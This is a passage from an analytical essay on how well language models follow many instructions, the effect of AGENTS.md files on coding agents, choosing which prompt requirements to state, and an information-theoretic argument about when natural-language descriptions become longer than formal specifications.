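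|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

More rules give a model more chances to fail, even if it follows each one as well as before, but this explains only part of the decline. If Sonnet 5 had followed 40 rules as reliably as it followed 10, it would have written a perfect essay about 77 per cent of the time (0.938⁴) instead of 23.8 per cent. The extra rules, which only required or banned particular words, were also easier than the ones on length and structure that every list included. Writing the rules as bullet points, plain text, prose or a table made no consistent difference.

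A long conversation doesn't seem to be the problem either. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of constraints separately from the number of turns. Most models succeeded about a third as often with three constraints as with one. Increasing the number of turns from four to ten had no detectable effect, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4 per cent of the tasks that a program could check.

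The newest models in these comparisons show a milder decline. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) had models write documents from an outline, with constraints attached to individual sections. As the constraints on short documents went from few to many, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 0.95 to 0.92 and Claude Fable 5's from 0.92 to 0.81. These scores give credit for each constraint met, so they will be higher than the share of documents that meet every constraint.

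Adding constraints to other sections barely affected how well the strongest models handled a given section. Attaching an instruction to the part of the work it concerns may therefore help. When constraints applied to the whole text, no model scored above 0.85. Most models' scores were about the same whether there were some of these constraints or many, so something other than their number must make them hard.

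### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects now include a file of standing instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It may describe the project's layout, explain how to run its tests and list the developers' conventions. Agents usually load it at the start of every job.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents with and without instruction files. On 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such a file, the file raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Files written by language models lowered the rate by 0.5 points on one set of tasks and 2 points on another, which could also be chance. The model-written files raised costs by 20 and 23 per cent on those two sets, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19 per cent.

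Two other experiments also found little or no change in success, but their results differ on the resources agents used. Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, compared agents on 124 proposed code changes and found that the median running time was 28.64 per cent lower with an instruction file. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3 per cent of runs without the file and 55.6 per cent with it, while Codex succeeded in 58.8 per cent without it and 56.9 per cent with it. With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

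These experiments measure the net effect of extra detail, which can help or hurt, and the instruction files had few misreadings of the task to rule out. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each request from the 138 tasks to make it precise enough for the tests, the reverse of deleting details from coding issues. Khatri found that in runs that nearly succeeded, the agents lacked programming skill, not information about the project. A file might still make the code follow conventions that matter to the developers, but the success rate would not reflect this if no test checks them.

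In Khatri's experiment, one project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, which an agent could otherwise learn only by wasting time. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.44 times per job instead of 3.67 and finished about a quarter sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, but it suggests how a file could save time in one project and waste it in another where there is nothing similar to warn about.

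The higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues measured came partly from agents doing what the files mentioned. Agents with a file ran more tests and read more of the project. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap is presumably because projects that mention uv are the ones that use it, but agents also used more project-specific tools when the researchers added a file to the same task.

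A developer wants an agent to follow a detail in her instruction file if it matters to her, but she may have written it long ago or only in passing. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90 per cent of choices, unless the researchers applied a one-sentence fix. Giving the reason for a rule might help an agent judge whether it still applies, but according to research cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), 74 per cent of the directives in such files give no reason.

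None of these studies isolates the effect of making an incidental detail look important. Researchers could measure this effect by adding a true but irrelevant detail to a complete request and counting how often the agent did something different.

### Choosing what to state

Yang and colleagues suggest testing answers against the full list of requirements but putting only those that improve the answers in the prompt. Their program tries a combination of requirements in the prompt, scores the answers on every requirement, including the unstated ones, and uses the scores to choose the next combination. Nineteen requirements allow more than half a million combinations, and the program tried nine prompts per search.

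They compared this with a second method, which rewrites the whole prompt using separate scores for each requirement. The table gives the average share of requirements that Llama 3.3 70B met, with the prompt's length in tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Task | All 19 stated | Chosen requirements | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining code | 75.4% (342) | 77.3% (187) | 84.2% (337) |
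| Travel advice | 80.3% (299) | 81.0% (170) | 81.1% (281) |
| Product descriptions | 83.5% (303) | 92.2% (147) | 91.3% (220) |

Choosing which requirements to state raised the average by 3.8 points, although most of the gain came from product descriptions. The reduction in length was a more dependable benefit. By the table's figures, the prompts were 43 to 51 per cent shorter, and they did at least as well. The program dropped formatting requirements most often, which makes sense because models tend to meet those by default.

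Rewriting gained 5.8 points, partly by merging related requirements and ordering them more logically. It also used more computing power. With the same amount of computing power, a version without separate scores came within 0.2 points of it on the code task.

The shortest prompt isn't always the best one. For a prompt about building websites, with 25 requirements, keeping only a selection of them cut the length by 72 per cent and raised the score from 44.1 to 47.4 per cent. Rewriting the prompt made it about 50 per cent longer and raised the score to 53.5 per cent.

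The developer has to repeat the selection when she changes models, because the new model may not do by default what the old one did. She also can't test for a requirement she hasn't thought of. If a program can check a rule, enforcing that rule outside the model may be safer. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks. Compliance was 88.3 per cent with the checks and 67.0 per cent when the same rules were only in the prompt.

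## How many bits a task needs: the task-specificity theorem

A prompt can grow so long that writing the thing itself would be easier than describing it. Wagner and colleagues, who distinguished inferred from indifferent omissions, try to calculate when that happens. They compare describing a result in natural language with specifying it directly in a formal language, which has fixed rules and no ambiguity. They count program code, sheet music and the pixel values of an image as formal languages.

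### Task specificity

In this framework, a task is the set of outputs that satisfy every constraint, whether the speaker states it or leaves the listener to infer it. The speaker has one particular output from this set in mind, called the envisioned output. Task specificity, written σ, is the least information a result can contain about the envisioned output and still be acceptable, allowing for a small chance of failure.

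Suppose a shop prints greeting cards with ten features, each of which has two options. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cards, and the shop considers them equally likely. A customer pictures one card but cares about only four of its features, so any of 64 cards would do. The specificity is

σ = log₂(1,024 / 64) = 4 bits

or one bit for each feature she cares about. If she would take any card, σ is 0. If she wants exactly the card she pictured, σ is 10 bits, which is the entropy H(Y), the average information needed to identify the envisioned output Y.

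The calculation assumes that customers who care about different options need different cards. If one card suited everybody, the shop could send it without asking, much as CLIPS could fetch the same yellow key for three different gems.

### From the envisioned output to the result

Wagner and colleagues treat a request as a chain:

envisioned output → task → words → result

The customer first drops the six features she doesn't care about, then leaves out details she expects the shop to infer. The shop makes a card from her words. Under a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, no step in such a chain can add information about the card she pictured. If the result must contain 4 bits of that information, her words must carry at least 4 bits of it.

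This chain leaves out context, which reduces the number of bits a listener needs from the speaker. Suppose the shop knows from earlier orders that the customer always wants gold lettering and a square card, which are two of her four features. That information reaches the card without passing through her words. The inequality still holds if everything is calculated given the context. Only 256 cards are now possible and 64 are still acceptable, so her words need to carry log₂(256 / 64) = 2 bits for the finished card to match what she wanted as closely as before.

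### The translation gap

People use natural language to talk about everything, so it isn't an ideal code for cards, images or programs. Wagner and colleagues call the extra bits it needs the translation gap. They define it as the relative entropy between how often people want each output in a particular domain and how probable its description is in natural language.

Their example is the yellow banana, which is common in pictures although people seldom mention its colour. As an invented illustration, suppose nine in ten bananas in pictures are yellow and the rest are green, while the phrases "yellow banana" and "green banana" are equally common. An ideal code for the colours in the pictures would average 0.47 bits per banana. A code based on the phrases would use 1 bit, so the gap is 0.53 bits.

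Wagner and colleagues attribute the gap to the open-endedness of language. They prove that the average gap over several domains equals the mismatch between the language and the average domain, plus a measure of how much the domains differ from each other. The proof is sound, but with n equally common domains the second part is at most log₂ n bits, the number needed to name the domain. For a thousand domains, that adds at most 10 bits to the description of an entire image or program, and a customer in a card shop doesn't have to name the domain at all. A large gap must therefore come mostly from a language that fits even the average domain badly. For example, English has no short phrase for the exact outline of a face.

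The gap may also be too small. Braverman and Juba point out that relative entropy is the right overhead when the speaker knows which ill-fitting distribution the code is built on. It is too low for someone writing a single prompt for an unfamiliar model, because they don't know the model's distribution and get no reply.

### The crossover

A formal specification states everything, including what the speaker doesn't care about. Its average length is H(Y) + R, where R is the formal language's redundancy, or the number of bits it uses beyond the minimum. For a description in natural language, Wagner and colleagues' Proposition 3.8 gives a minimum length of σ plus the translation gap. The two are equal at

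σ* = H(Y) + R − translation gap

Below σ*, a description may be shorter than the formal specification. At σ* or above, according to the theorem, it can't be.

Suppose the card shop has an order form with ten tick boxes and an eleventh that repeats one of them as a check. The form carries 11 bits, and R is 1. If the translation gap is 3 bits, σ* is 10 + 1 − 3 = 8, so a customer who cares about eight or more features should fill in the form.

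The threshold matters only if the gap is larger than R. Otherwise a description could be as short as the formal specification even when every detail matters. Wagner and colleagues expect specialised languages to suit their domains better than natural language does, but acknowledge that some formal languages are more redundant than natural language. They also note that real descriptions contain wasted words and often take several attempts, which lowers the threshold. The effort of learning a formal language, they add, raises it.

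### The weak step

Proposition 3.8 fails when the speaker needs to say very little. If any card will do, she can send an empty message, but the formula gives a minimum length of 3 bits.

The proof adds the translation gap, incurred by putting the instruction into natural language, to the σ bits that the words must carry. But the gap measures the extra bits needed to describe the whole output, and a customer who mentions only four of ten features doesn't need the extra bits for the other six. The appendix doesn't justify this step, since its only proof is the one about average gaps across domains.

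A corrected bound would charge only for what the speaker describes. Suppose the 3 bits are spread evenly over the features, at 0.3 bits each:

| Features the customer cares about | Minimum by Proposition 3.8 | Description, paying only for what it mentions | Order form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| 4 | 7 | 5.2 | 11 |
| 8 | 11 | 10.4 | 11 |
| 9 | 12 | 11.7 | 11 |
| 10 | 13 | 13 | 11 |

At eight features, the description is shorter than the form, which the theorem rules out. If one hard-to-describe feature caused the whole gap, a customer who didn't care about that feature could describe the other nine in 9 bits.

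The result for full specification doesn't depend on the faulty step. A speaker who describes everything must cover the whole gap, so the form is shorter whenever the gap exceeds R. The description is then longer than the form at full specificity but shorter at zero specificity, so the two lengths must cross somewhere in between. Ignoring wasted words and failed attempts, the published formula gives the earliest possible crossover, and the actual one may be much later.

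### A picture in words

Wagner and colleagues illustrate full specification with an image of 250 × 250 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, and each value has 256 possible levels, so there are

256^(3 × 250 × 250) = 2^1,500,000

possible images. A character chosen from an alphabet of 32 carries 5 bits, so telling all these images apart takes 300,000 characters, about as many as in a novel.

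But the image file also contains 1.5 million bits, so the calculation doesn't show that a description in words is longer than the pixel values. It assumes a perfect code in which every string of characters, however meaningless, stands for a different image. English carries much less information per character than that. In 1951 Shannon estimated roughly one bit per character for printed English, which would make the description about 1.5 million characters long.

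This is the worst case, since nearly all of those images look like television static, and Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that people want far fewer. Photographs have regular patterns, so compression can shrink their files and raw pixel values have a large R. Bits are also a poor measure of effort here, because a photographer can produce the whole file by pressing a button.

### What happens when people write image prompts

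Wagner and colleagues cite *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) as evidence for the crossover. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected prompts posted in a public channel for the image generator Midjourney and sorted them into 107,051 threads, each meant to contain one person's attempts at one image. In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, the prompts grew longer and grammatically more complex on average. Wagner and colleagues take this to mean that users were spelling out what they had first expected the model to infer.

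The tangram pairs did the opposite, probably in part because a human partner can learn agreed names, while Midjourney couldn't adapt to its user.

The lengthening is weaker evidence than it seems. The long threads are 0.6 per cent of the total, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues say the effects they found are not large. Prompts that produced an image the user chose to enlarge averaged 16.7 words, and the rest averaged 14.8. Threads whose prompts got longer started with fairly short ones, those whose prompts got shorter started with fairly long ones, and both groups ended at about the same length. Chance would produce some of this, because an unusually short prompt is likely to be followed by a longer one. But users may also have been moving towards a length that worked, rather than adding detail until words became impractical.

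Some of the extra words didn't describe the picture. Users increasingly added "magic words" such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which were popular because people believed they made images look better. Wagner and colleagues interpret this as users narrowing the translation gap by writing in the model's own style. If so, the gap depends partly on how well the speaker knows the listener and isn't a fixed property of the language.

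The Midjourney data can't locate a crossover because nobody knew exactly which image each user wanted, or compared the prompts with the work of drawing it. *ArtWhisperer* (2023) avoided the first problem by asking people to reproduce a given image. Only 48.6 per cent of their revisions improved the score.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues had 1,893 people make at least ten attempts each at reproducing a target image. People randomly assigned to the newer generator, DALL-E 3, wrote prompts 24 per cent longer than people using DALL-E 2 did, and the difference grew with each attempt. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of both sets of prompts, so the extra words were probably descriptive.

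This may not contradict the idea that a better listener needs fewer words, because people using DALL-E 3 also got closer to the target. When the researchers gave DALL-E 3 the prompts written for DALL-E 2, it achieved only about half of that improvement. The other half came from people writing prompts that used the new model's abilities. They could have matched the DALL-E 2 results with less effort, but the experiment offered a bonus for the closest matches.

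For a third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, which removed 58 per cent of the newer model's advantage. GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or slightly changed the meaning. Guessing what the user left out is useful when many images would be acceptable, but this task had only one right answer.

A description's length in words is a poor substitute for σ, because longer descriptions don't necessarily carry more information. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) had one model reconstruct a single picture from increasingly long prose descriptions of the same objects and relationships, and the reconstructions barely improved. They improved steadily when the researchers added labelled fields for details such as each object's position. The researchers also trained models on 15 kinds of caption, measuring a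 caption's information by how much better another model could predict its words after seeing the image. Models trained on more informative captions had lower error, and prose and labelled fields followed the same trend.

### Whether better models will make formal languages unnecessary

At London Tech Week in 2025, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that the new programming language is "human", according to dig.watch's *Nvidia’s Huang*. In *On Natural Language Programming*, Syme (2025) makes the more careful claim that well-written natural language is now enough to guide computers through useful tasks repeatedly.

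CodeSpeak is a tool that generates programs from plain-English specifications. Its makers say that much code consists of details that "go without saying" for people, and that programmers had to write them out only because machines couldn't infer them. In the theorem's terms, details that a listener can infer are redundant, so a better model makes R larger for the same code. If R exceeds the translation gap, the theorem no longer gives a useful threshold.

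Wagner and colleagues reply that the gap will remain no matter how capable models become. They are right that no model can infer an arbitrary choice known only to the speaker, so she will always have to supply it. But she may not need a formal language to do so, and a well-informed listener can narrow the gap. For example, a listener who knows that most of the bananas are yellow can take "banana" to mean a yellow one.

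Software is also rarely close to fully specified, because many different programs do the same job. *All You Need is Specs?* (2026) releases a library with no code, only a written specification and tests for five functions that convert between times and phrases like "3 hours ago". Its author has tried it successfully in seven programming languages. Leaving the language unspecified is an indifferent omission. The tests are more like a formal specification, since a program either passes them or doesn't.

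Larger programs are harder to specify in this way. In Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez examines the specification for Symphony, an OpenAI program that coordinates coding agents. She argues that much of it amounts to code, because it lists database fields, formulas and whole algorithms. She asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without errors, it made no progress on a request to create an empty repository. This was one attempt in March 2026, and a newer model might succeed. The specification was also only a sixth of the size of the original code, so describing the program still took less text than writing it.

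In *The end of programming*, Dix (2026) expects hand-written code to all but disappear. His main example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. One developer directed AI agents to translate it from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days, producing more than a million lines. This is an impressive example of how little a person may need to write, but the agents had the complete Zig program to work from, so almost all the information about what Bun should do was already in a formal language.

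Wagner and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of language, because the speaker may care about some parts of a task much more than others. She could describe the mood of a portrait in words and sketch the layout. Brooker (2025) expects programmers to work mostly in natural language and return to languages such as Rust and SQL when that doesn't work, which he doesn't see as a failure. The customer in the card shop could ask for "something cheerful in blue" and tick boxes only for the features she finds hard to describe.
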